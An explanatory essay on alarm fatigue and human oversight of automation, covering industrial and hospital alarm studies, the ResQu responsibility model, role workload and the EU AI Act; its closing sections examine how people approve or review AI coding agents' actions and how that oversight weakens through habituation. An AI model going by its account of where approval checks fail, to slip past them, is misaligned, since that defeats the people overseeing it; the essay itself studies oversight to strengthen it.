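Engineers have several ways to remove nuisance alarms. When a reading hovers around its threshold, a delay holds back the alarm until the reading has stayed past the threshold for a set time. A dead band lets the alarm reset only after the reading has returned well inside the normal range. If several alarms always occur together, the system can combine them into one. It can also suppress alarms that the plant's current state explains, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that staff have switched off. *Employing Eye Trackers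 to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) cites work on helicopters in which a model of how faults cause one another cut alarms by 80%.

Industrial guidance sets targets for how often operators should receive alarms. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. The British guide EEMUA 191 also recommends an average of no more than one every ten minutes. The international standard on alarm management is IEC 62682.

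These targets limit the number of alarms but not the work each one causes. One alarm every ten minutes takes up 1.3% of an operator's time if each check lasts 8 seconds, and 50% if it lasts five minutes. A plant could also meet the targets with alarms that are all false, or by setting its alarm thresholds so high that it misses real events.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes a test of alarm reduction with professional operators. Six two-person crews each handled 16 simulated disturbances in a realistic nuclear control room in Norway. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about half, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about three-quarters. The operators preferred the largest reduction and identified no important information that it had removed. But their performance, workload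 and awareness of the plant's state hardly changed. The researchers think this was because the displays were good and the crews changed how they gathered information. With only six crews, the test could also have missed moderate effects.

A reduction of that size could matter more in an alarm flood. Before the Milford Haven explosion, removing three-quarters of the alarms would have cut the work of checking them from 37 minutes to about 9, which the two operators had time for. This assumes that the software could have identified the redundant alarms in a disturbance its designers may not have foreseen. Wrongly suppressing an alarm is also most dangerous in such a disturbance. The nuclear operators wanted suppressed alarms to remain available on a separate display, which reduces the danger only if someone thinks to look at it.

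### Results from hospitals

Hospitals have cut alarms substantially by changing the limits that trigger them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care research, cites a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% reduced needless alarms by up to 43%. The review urges caution about such findings.

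*Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* describes a pilot study in which staff feedback guided four rounds of changes to alarm settings on wards that treated 736 neurological and neurosurgical patients. The final settings produced 2.3 alarms per patient per day, close to the target of two. Calls to the emergency response team, transfers to intensive care and unplanned deaths were all lower than in the five months before the wards had the monitoring system, but only the fall in calls was statistically reliable. Because the comparison is with a period without the system, it can't show whether the final settings missed problems that the original ones would have caught.

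Delaying alarms can remove even more of them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the low-oxygen limit from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of those alarms, a 10-second delay 42%, and both together 55%. The paper calls these figures hypothetical maximums because the data did not show which patients would have recovered without help. In the Nairobi newborn unit, a 30-second delay could remove up to 87% of alarms. Masabo and colleagues cite analyses in which adjusting delays to patients' conditions did not compromise the monitoring of critical events.

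A delay makes true alarms sound later. Thirty seconds is short compared with the several minutes that nurses often take to respond, and nurses could make up the lost time if fewer needless alarms led them to respond sooner. But the delay could be fatal for a patient whose heart has stopped. Hospitals can avoid this danger by delaying only alarms for slower or less serious changes.

Alarm limits also need regular adjustment, which takes work. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses with a reminder tool adjusted limits more often than a control group. Their group also had fewer repeated alarms and faster responses, though these were before-and-after comparisons. By contrast, when the Israeli units studied by Ron and colleagues gave nurses authority over the limits, staff reacted to about the same share of alarms as before.

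Some programmes could take routine alerts away from nurses altogether. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* estimates that automated workflows could process about 86% of alerts in a remote patient monitoring programme. The estimate is a projection from past data and doesn't measure what nurses would do with the time saved.

None of these hospital studies counted events that staff noticed without an alarm, so they can't show whether fewer alarms left nurses more attentive to the rest of the ward. Quieter wards could also make staff complacent and less likely to catch a problem that no longer sets off an alarm under the new limits.

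### Quieter alarms for readings the operator has seen

Alarms about problems the operator is already watching add little, so Herdt and colleagues tried to identify such alarms with an eye tracker. Twenty-four engineering students kept the water level in a tank between 20% and 60% while watching a simulated plant on another screen and clicking on any reading they expected to set off an alarm. Each trial contained one alarm.

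The system showed every alarm but made some less noticeable, using a yellow outline with no sound instead of a yellow highlight with a chime. It did this if the student had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm. Depending on the version, the reading also had to be near its limit, fluctuating widely or on course to cross the limit.

Students preferred the quieter alarms, but none of the three versions reliably improved their control of the tank. This may be because the students concentrated on the tank and seldom looked at the plant long enough to trigger the feature. The tank task also had no sounds of its own for the chime to compete with.

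A more serious problem is that people may look at a reading without expecting an alarm. Herdt and colleagues give conflicting totals for the alarms the system quietened, 65 and 125 out of 432. The larger total agrees better with their other results. If it is right, students correctly predicted only 36 of the 125 alarms. Even if the smaller total is right, they failed to predict 29 of the 65. Some may have expected an alarm but been too busy to click, while others may have looked twice because the reading confused them.

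If the system wrongly infers that an operator already knows about a problem, it weakens a true alarm that the operator needs. Herdt and colleagues suggest restoring the full alarm if the operator doesn't respond, which would limit the harm but still delay the response. They did not test the method with false alarms or professional operators, so nobody knows whether it would save more time than would be lost to late responses to real events.

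## Measuring how much the human contributes

Most remedies for false alarms leave the final decision with the operator, who usually also answers for the outcome. But an operator who always does what the alarm system indicates has no influence of their own on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much difference the person makes. Their model measures only causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on what happens, and not role responsibility, the duties an organization gives them.

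### Uncertainty and the human share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an operator acts in a share q of situations and holds back in the rest, the entropy of the operator's decision X, in bits, is

H(X) = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

A decision between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss. If the operator acts in only 10% of situations, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits because the decision is easier to predict, and always guessing "no action" would be right nine times in ten. If the operator always does the same thing, the entropy is 0.

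The decision is usually easier to predict for someone who knows what the alarm system signalled. The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about the decision X that remains for someone who knows the signal Y. Where the operator has the final say, Douer and Meyer define the human share of causal responsibility as

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the signal completely determines the decision, and 1 if the decision has no connection with the signal. A more general version also covers systems that can act by themselves. It takes the uncertainty that remains about the final action once everything the automation measured, concluded and chose is known, and divides it by the total uncertainty about that action.

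Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used a quality-control task. A worker sees a rectangle for each product and decides whether to discard the product. Of the products, 40% are defective. Their rectangles tend to be taller, but the heights of defective and sound products overlap so much that the worker's sensitivity (d′) is only 1. An alarm system with separate information shows a red light for products it classifies as defective and a green light for the others. A correct decision earns 1 point, discarding a sound product loses 1 and accepting a defective one loses 2.

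A worker who uses all this information perfectly will discard a product on weaker evidence after a red light than after a green one. The table shows how such a worker would behave with a weak alarm system (d′ = 1) and a strong one (d′ = 2.3).

| | Weak alarm system | Strong alarm system |
|---|---|---|
| Products discarded after a red light | 79% | 98% |
| Products discarded after a green light | 16% | 1% |
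| Uncertainty about the decision, light unknown | 0.99 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Uncertainty about the decision, light known | 0.68 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Human share | 69% | 12% |

With the weak system, the worker often overrules the light, and the pair makes about 51 fewer errors per 1,000 products than the system would alone. With the strong system, the worker rarely has good enough evidence to overrule the light and prevents only about 3 errors per 1,000.

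Douer and Meyer (2018) applied the model to a weapon that finds and classifies targets automatically. The human share fell below 20% when the system was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and was close to 0 when it was more than three times as sensitive. The share was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only abort it, because the model leaves out time and the operator had the same information in both cases.

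### The best a pair can do

A person and an alarm system with different information can do better together than either could alone. Douer and Meyer use a limit derived by Pollack and Madans:

d′max = √(d′human² + d′automation²)

Suppose the person and the system each get a reading, and that the random errors in the two readings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. In critical situations, each reading is higher on average by that partner's d′. The best way to combine the readings is to multiply each by its partner's d′ and add the results. The combined score is then higher on average by d′human² + d′automation² in critical situations, and its standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing this increase by the standard deviation gives the limit, √(d′human² + d′automation²).

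A person with a sensitivity of 1 working beside a system with a sensitivity of 3 can therefore raise the pair's combined sensitivity to at most √10, or about 3.16. If half of all situations are critical and both kinds of error are equally bad, this reduces wrong decisions from about 67 to 57 per 1,000. That reduction could be worth a salary in some jobs, but achieving it requires the system to share its full reading. If the system only gives a yes or no, a person with a sensitivity of 1 would prevent less than one error per 1,000 decisions, even if they made the best possible use of both that answer and their own observations.

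The person also adds less if the person and the automation tend to make the same mistakes. In this example, if the correlation between their errors is one third, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of 3, so the person adds nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise attributes the performance of a person with an AI aid to how much the aid adds to what the person already knows and how well the person uses the aid.

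### Pairs that do worse than one partner

Real human-automation pairs often perform below the limit, and even below the better partner alone. In the quality-control experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, students averaged a d′ of 1.79 when they judged products alone. With the strong system, whose d′ was 2.6, students who got no feedback reached only 2.0, so they would have done better by always following the system. Feedback raised their result to 2.48, still below the system's own 2.6. The weak system, whose d′ was 1.05, lowered students' d′ to 1.6 with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer cite five earlier studies in which the pair also did worse than the automation alone.

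Douer and Meyer found a similar shortfall when they compared the human share their model predicts with what people did. They gave 60 students the rectangle task, half with rectangles that allowed a d′ of 1 and half with rectangles that allowed 2.3. Each student judged 100 products with each alarm system, and only the last 50 counted.

| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible d′ together | Actual d′ together |
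|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model correctly predicted the order of the four shares and came fairly close on three of the four values. The exception was the share for poor judges with a strong system, which was almost four times what it should have been. Their extra influence made the results worse, since the system alone would have reached 2.3. The third row is weaker evidence that a pair can do worse than its better partner, because the researchers set the students' sensitivity through the overlap of the rectangles and did not test the students without an alarm system.

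A second experiment, with 30 students, tested what happens when a strong system has a very low threshold. The students had a d′ of 1 and both systems had a d′ of 2.3, but one system flagged 99.6% of defective products and 65% of sound ones. Only about half of its red lights were correct, compared with 99% of its green ones. The model predicted a human share of 73% with this system, but the students' share was 85%. They mostly went wrong after a green light, when they kept relying on the rectangles although the light was almost always right. Their d′ with this system was only 1.0, no better than with the rectangles alone. With the other system, whose threshold suited the payoffs, the students' share was again far too large (43% instead of 12%).

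Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability. Wiczorek and Meyer expected the same explanation to hold in their experiment but came to doubt it, because their students' confidence in their own judgement did not predict how much they relied on the system. The students also followed the weak system too often, when overconfident people would be expected to ignore it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see the task as teamwork and feel that both partners should contribute, whatever their abilities. They note that Bahrami and colleagues (2010) found a similar loss when two people of unequal ability made decisions together.

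Inconsistency may also have inflated the measured share, because a student who sometimes clicks at random is harder to predict from the light. But inconsistency probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the first experiment, the strong system's lights should have shifted the poor judges' standard for discarding a product by 3.9 standard deviations but shifted it by only 2.0.

### How much people feel they contribute

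Douer and Meyer also asked students to rate how much they had relied on each system and how much it had added, then converted the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for the student's contribution. In the first experiment, poor judges averaged 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one, while good judges averaged 4.9 and 3.9. Across both experiments, these scores rose and fell with the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 between the averages for six conditions.

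The poor judges therefore seem to have noticed that they contributed less with a strong system, though they still contributed too much. The comparison can't show whether they felt the right amount of responsibility, because Douer and Meyer rescaled the ratings before comparing them with the shares. The questions were also mostly about using the system, and people can rely heavily on an alarm and still feel the outcome is their fault. The students' opinion of the system's ability explained their ratings better than their measured share did.

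In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had 30 students do the rectangle task while 30 others each sat behind one of them and watched. Both groups gave similar ratings of how much the person contributed. But those who did the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations, while the observers didn't take enough account of the system's abilities.

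### What the share leaves out

The ratio measures how unpredictable a person's decisions are to someone who knows the alarm system's signals, not how useful those decisions are. A person who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) finds a similar problem with a score that uses information theory to measure human contributions to AI-assisted writing. If the score is read as a measure of importance, it gives too much credit for rare strings of text, even ones anyone could have copied.

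A large share can also be a sign of poor alarms. Suppose an operator in the simulated chemical plant checked every alarm, responded only to the true ones and did nothing while the system was silent. By the formula, the operator's share would be about 79% at a PPV of 0.1 and 37% at a PPV of 0.9, even though the operator handles every alarm correctly in both cases. The ratio also leaves out the time spent checking alarms, which is time taken from other tasks.

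The applications of the model also assume that the person and the system judge the same events. In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer assume that the system detects every object and only has to classify it, so an operator gets no credit for spotting something the system didn't detect. In the rectangle task, nobody could stop the production line or repair the alarm system. These three actions are some of the most useful an operator can take, because the automation can't easily do them.

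Even when the model includes such an action, a rare one adds little to the operator's measured share. Suppose an operator follows the system in 9,999 of 10,000 decisions and overrules it once, and half of the system's signals are alarms. The operator's share is about 0.15%, even if that one decision prevents an explosion. The size of the disaster affects when an ideal operator should overrule the system, but the entropy formula does not weight decisions by their consequences.

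Some of these problems come from the examples, not the general model, which allows any number of situations and actions. An analyst could include a fire that sets off no alarm, or a button that stops the plant, but would have to estimate how often each situation occurs and how people respond, which is hardest for events nobody has foreseen. Douer and Meyer describe the model as a first step. They acknowledge that it leaves out time and assumes stable conditions, and they recommend recalculating the human share as people learn and testing how much it changes under different assumptions. They also argue that a rough ratio of human to machine ability is often enough to show whether the human share is large or small. The ratio works for a fixed classification task but doesn't help with events outside it.

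Two papers suggest describing people's contributions without reducing them to a single number. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classifies human involvement by its causal role, separating people who help make a decision from those who correct it. This classification would include the operator who stops the system. The paper adds that a person also needs the ability, information and authority to carry out that role. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted research, argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless it specifies what it measures. The ResQu share does specify this, but a manager who reads "12% responsible" could easily take it for a measure of effort, value or fault.

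### A small share and blame

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to the milk-container alert described earlier. The operator's share was zero, because an ideal operator would obey every alert. The researchers also described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control room operator thought this was mostly the right decision, but the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker held the operator in the incident almost entirely responsible. In another, an operator left to check an alert that turned out to be true, which delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the five approved, but three held the operator responsible for the loss. The researchers call these answers anecdotal.

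The managers may have had a point about the ruined milk. The model assumes that operators remember correctly nine times in ten whether a container is empty. Only about one alert in 3,900 was false. Given the researchers' figures for the two kinds of loss, a check would therefore be worthwhile only if the operator had evidence about 580 times as likely with a full container as with an empty one. But the shift manager had filled this container half an hour earlier, and a full one usually lasts four hours. The operator could have called to ask, as the supervisor pointed out. An average share of zero therefore doesn't settle whether the operator acted well on that occasion.

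Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, extended the model to single past events with two separate measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person's own observation. The other compares the expected value of the chosen action, U(chosen), with that of the best action available at the time, U(best):

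reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

In one example, an alarm alone would make a critical event 72% likely, but the person's observation strongly suggests that there is no such event, and the two sources together make it only 8% likely. The person ignores the alarm, which turns out to have been correct. By this measure, the person supplies 79% of the information, but the decision gets the highest possible score for reasonableness because ignoring the alarm was clearly the best choice at the time.

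A guard who sees nothing except the alarm contributes no information, so the first measure is zero. It is still unreasonable for the guard to ignore an alarm that is nearly always true when responding would take little effort. The size of a person's share therefore doesn't determine whether they are to blame.

The reasonableness score has its own weakness, because it depends on the units of the payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the second-best action scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would reduce that to about 9%, even though the choice would be the same. The score is therefore better for identifying the best action than for measuring how bad another one was.

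People seem to assign blame mainly by conduct. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked 628 people across three studies to judge short scenarios about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than those that followed it, whether the agent was a person or a machine. They also blamed the person less when they blamed the machine more, and vice versa.

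## Defining roles that people can carry out

When people judge operators by what they did, it matters whether the job allowed them to act differently. One person often has six duties: checking alarms, deciding how to respond, watching for what the system misses, doing other work, taking over in a failure and answering for the result. Each duty sounds reasonable by itself, but organizations seldom add up the time all six take.

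In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained that such jobs come about because designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left mostly to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both. Operators' skills fade without practice, yet they need those skills most during a failure. Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

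Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) names three problems with how people and automation work together. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Disuse is ignoring it or switching it off, often because of false alarms. Abuse is automating a task without considering how this affects the people who work with it, so that their role becomes a by-product of the technology.

### A worked role description

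Suppose a control room operator receives ten alarms an hour, one of them true. Checking an alarm takes 90 seconds, and responding to a true one takes three minutes. The operator also spends 12 minutes an hour scanning the displays for anything the alarms missed, and 24 minutes on other work such as phone calls and records. These numbers are invented, but a real control room could use its own. In the table, "alarms" means checking every alarm, deciding what to do and responding to the true ones. The bad hour has twice as many alarms and the same PPV.

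| Duties given to one person | Time busy, ordinary hour | Time busy, bad hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 30% | 60% |
| Alarms and watching | 50% | 80% |
| Alarms and other work | 70% | 100% |
| Alarms, watching and other work | 90% | 120% |
| Watching and other work, with no alarms | 60% | 60% |

By the 70% rule of thumb, this operator can combine alarms with either watching or other work in an ordinary hour, but not with both. In a bad hour, alarms need to be the only duty. All three duties would fit within an ordinary hour, but they would leave only six minutes for delays, rest and surprises. When time runs short, the operator will probably skip the watching first, because nobody notices when it isn't done.

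The table doesn't include taking over when the automation fails, because that needs all of the operator's attention. During a 20-minute takeover, about three ordinary alarms will arrive, and the failure will usually set off many more. The role description therefore has to name someone else who can answer them. It also has to include practice at working without the automation, or the operator won't have the skill to take over.

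Being accountable for the result takes none of an operator's time, but whether it is fair to hold them accountable depends on their other duties. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. The first three together are enough for moral responsibility. Control includes the ability to stay attentive, which a person watching an uneventful fleet of driverless vehicles may lack. In the example, an operator who never had time to look at the displays lacked the knowledge to catch a missed event, although they may still be to blame if they hid the overload.

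### Automating the response

When nobody can check an alarm but designers can achieve a PPV above 0.5, Manzey and colleagues see no real need for a person and would automate the response. Most of the students in their study complied with nearly all such alarms anyway, and a person without other information can't do better than comply.

That dividing line assumes that responding to a false alarm does as much harm as ignoring a true one. If it does four times as much, the line moves to 0.8. Operators who have to shut down a plant might also comply less readily than students who only have to click a button. Real operators also often have information that the alarm system lacks, as when a pilot gets an icing alert in warm, dry air.

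Operators also need a way to stop an automated response when the alarm is false. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation acted on a faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Designers can also choose something between full automation and a free human decision. On the ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer acts at level 5 if the person approves, and at level 6 unless the person objects within a set time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that this one step changes the kind of role, since an action can't happen without the approval, whereas a veto diverts an action that would otherwise go ahead. The difference matters most when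 the operator is busy, because a level 5 action waits for the operator while a level 6 action goes ahead when the time runs out. A veto therefore suits cases in which failing to act is worse than acting wrongly. But the time limit has to be longer than a check takes, because an operator who needs 90 seconds to check an alarm and has 30 seconds to object can only guess.

### Requiring a fixed response

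When the PPV is below 0.5 and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm. Without such orders, many people will ignore some alarms, as the student participants did. Operators should also keep checking the raw data if they can't rely on the system to raise an alarm whenever there is a problem. Manzey and colleagues report that binding orders are already usual for collision-avoidance advisories in airliners and are the most common procedure in chemical plant control rooms.

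Collision avoidance shows why a fixed response can be better than judgement. The equipment in two converging aircraft coordinates its advice, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. In 2002, one crew over Überlingen in Germany followed a controller's instruction to descend when their system advised a climb. The other crew descended as their system advised, and the collision killed all 71 people on both aircraft. Pilots must now follow the advice unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

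This works partly because the advisories are rare and the manoeuvre is short. For frequent alarms, a binding order can take more time than checking. If a check takes s minutes and a response takes r minutes, the average time per alarm is

Check first: s + PPV × r

Always respond: r

Always responding is quicker than checking first only if s is greater than (1 − PPV) × r. In the worked example, checking first takes an average of 1.8 minutes per alarm, including the response to true alarms, and always responding takes 3. A binding order to respond would therefore raise the time spent on alarms from 30% of the hour to 50%, and responses to false alarms would disrupt the process nine times an hour. If nine in ten alarms were true, always responding would be quicker, at 3 minutes per alarm compared with 4.2. Manzey and colleagues propose binding orders only where no check is possible, so an organization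 that could provide a check should make this comparison before it writes the rule.

None of their experiments tested a binding order, so they can't show how long people would keep obeying one that is usually pointless. The order to keep checking the raw data also requires people to watch again, which takes a fifth of the hour in the example.

### Dividing the work or limiting the alarms

An organization could instead give alarm checking and general watching to different people. In the worked example, one person could do the watching for three operators in 36 minutes an hour, which would leave each operator busy 70% of the time. Alarms would no longer distract the watcher from events that don't trigger an alarm.

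The watcher would then have the monotonous job that Bainbridge thought nobody could do for more than half an hour, so people would have to swap roles often. A watcher with three processes would also know each less well, and each person might assume that the other had seen a problem. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* supports separating the roles to some extent. It warns that the same person may both take part in a decision and oversee it, and says designers should treat this as a problem to solve. But none of the alarm experiments described earlier compared one person doing both jobs with two people doing one each.

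A limit on the number of alarms is easier to calculate. If the example operator keeps all three duties and a ceiling of 70%, only six minutes an hour remain for alarms. At 1.8 minutes each, that allows about three alarms an hour, half the acceptable rate in industrial guidance, which is one every ten minutes. Giving the other seven to a colleague requires more staff, and removing them with software will also remove some true alarms. A limit set for ordinary hours also fails during an alarm flood, when every colleague is likely to be busy.

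### Laws that keep a person in charge

Many laws require a person to oversee automated decisions, whether or not anyone has worked out the workload. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components, "effectively" while they are in use. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

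These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

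Article 14 gives particular weight to risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The person is therefore there largely to handle what the engineers could not fix, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

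There are still good reasons to involve a person. People may be better at judging unusual cases and taking social norms into account, and someone with authority can stop a system that its designers misjudged. Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which people caught errors by automated systems, but call the evidence mixed. They also describe a narrower job for the person. The machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions.

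Article 14 lists most of the six duties but not how much time a person needs for them. Another article requires organizations to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. A company might try to comply by giving a trained person a stop button, even if that person receives 20 alarms an hour. The standards are unfinished, so it is unclear whether regulators would consider this oversight effective.

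For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 90% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%. But two people who look at the same misleading image will often make the same mistake, so the real gain will be smaller. The second check also doubles the staff time.

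### Critics of nominal oversight

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that oversight policies can do harm if people can't oversee algorithms as intended. Governments can then use a flawed algorithm because a person is formally in charge, and the policy reduces scrutiny without fixing the problem. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary, Green wants evidence that people can provide this oversight before anyone relies on it.

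Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without describing what the person does. Adding a person with little influence may also remove legal protections from those affected, because some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

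Wilson and colleagues report no measurements of their own, but they cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in decision tasks. The gap was clearest where the AI was better than the person, as in the quality-control experiments described earlier. This is evidence against adding a person to improve accuracy, but the pair may still do better than the person alone.

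Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied who gets blamed after accidents with automated systems, and uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold an operator responsible although the operator had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers. The dairy staff may have done something similar when they held a colleague almost entirely responsible for obeying a false alert.

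Elish's cases are high-profile accidents and the news coverage of them, so they can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. None of these criticisms shows that removing the person would be safer. They are strongest against roles like the one in which 90% of the hour is already full, because the organization can name someone as the overseer even though that person has no time to do the job.

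### Rebuilding the machine for joint work

Some designers think it is a mistake to divide the work between person and machine first and connect the two afterwards. David Woods, who wrote *Systems with Human Monitors* with Sorkin, has long argued that designers should treat them as one system. Jalaeian and colleagues turn this approach into 14 design rules. One is that people must be able to increase or reduce their involvement as needed, which requires ability and time. If other tasks overload them, they will be "held responsible for automated actions they cannot possibly control".

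Another rule is that technology should interrupt people as little as possible. The mildest designs only display data. Stronger ones highlight something, recommend an action, interrupt until the person responds, or take control. Misleading interruptions do the most damage when they are hard to resist. Displays should also help people see when the automation has misread the situation, which it can't detect itself. For example, a hospital monitor could show a marathon runner's normal resting heart rate beside the current one, so that a nurse can see at a glance that the alarm's lower limit doesn't suit this patient.

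Such a display shortens each check and may help people notice problems that trigger no alarm. But because it never interrupts, it works only if someone looks at it, which gives people more to monitor. They may also overlook it, since pilots in windshear missed even a loud alarm. The rules come from a review of 120 articles, and 21 practitioners tried out successive versions. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the rules improve performance.

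### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many programmers now have a job much like answering alarms, because the AI agents they use to write and run software stop to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Unlike alarms, these requests are usually triggered by the type of action rather than a sign of danger, so nearly all are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. These rates can't establish that, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another.

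In a controlled experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

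The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked through quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic, which sells the agent, doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check blocked, so nobody can calculate its PPV from these figures. Still, the testers missed so many obvious dangers that the role is probably unworkable despite these reservations.

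The time it takes to read requests partly explains the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. At 15 seconds each, reading 200 of them takes 50 minutes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user reads for more than four hours for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile to protect a company's database but perhaps not a folder of test files. If the user would recognize only one danger in six, stopping one takes about 25 hours of reading.

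Many requests are also hard to judge. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Of those, 80 involved a user who had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved a request that included too little explanation. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files, so even a user who reads the request carefully can't check the script's effects.

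In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence of trust. The practitioners still wanted a lasting record of what the agent had accessed so they could review its work later.

Users seem to move away from approving each step as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's agent let about 20% of sessions run without any approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting the agent rather than approving each step may be a better use of their time, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

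### Reviewing the code an agent has written

Programmers often review an agent's finished code as well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that this review can't replace checking the agent's actions, because a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

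Yu and colleagues think that, as their workload grew, reviewers got used to the agents' code and inspected it less. However, better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers didn't measure code quality. They suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. Hiding a few known faults in the code would test attention more directly, as the dangerous command did in Anthropic's experiment.

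### Which roles suit people who oversee agents

Anthropic has largely chosen to automate approval. Its automated check has been the default for most individual and team users since August 2026. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This limits the number of requests people receive and lets them focus on the most important ones, but they depend on the automated check for everything else.

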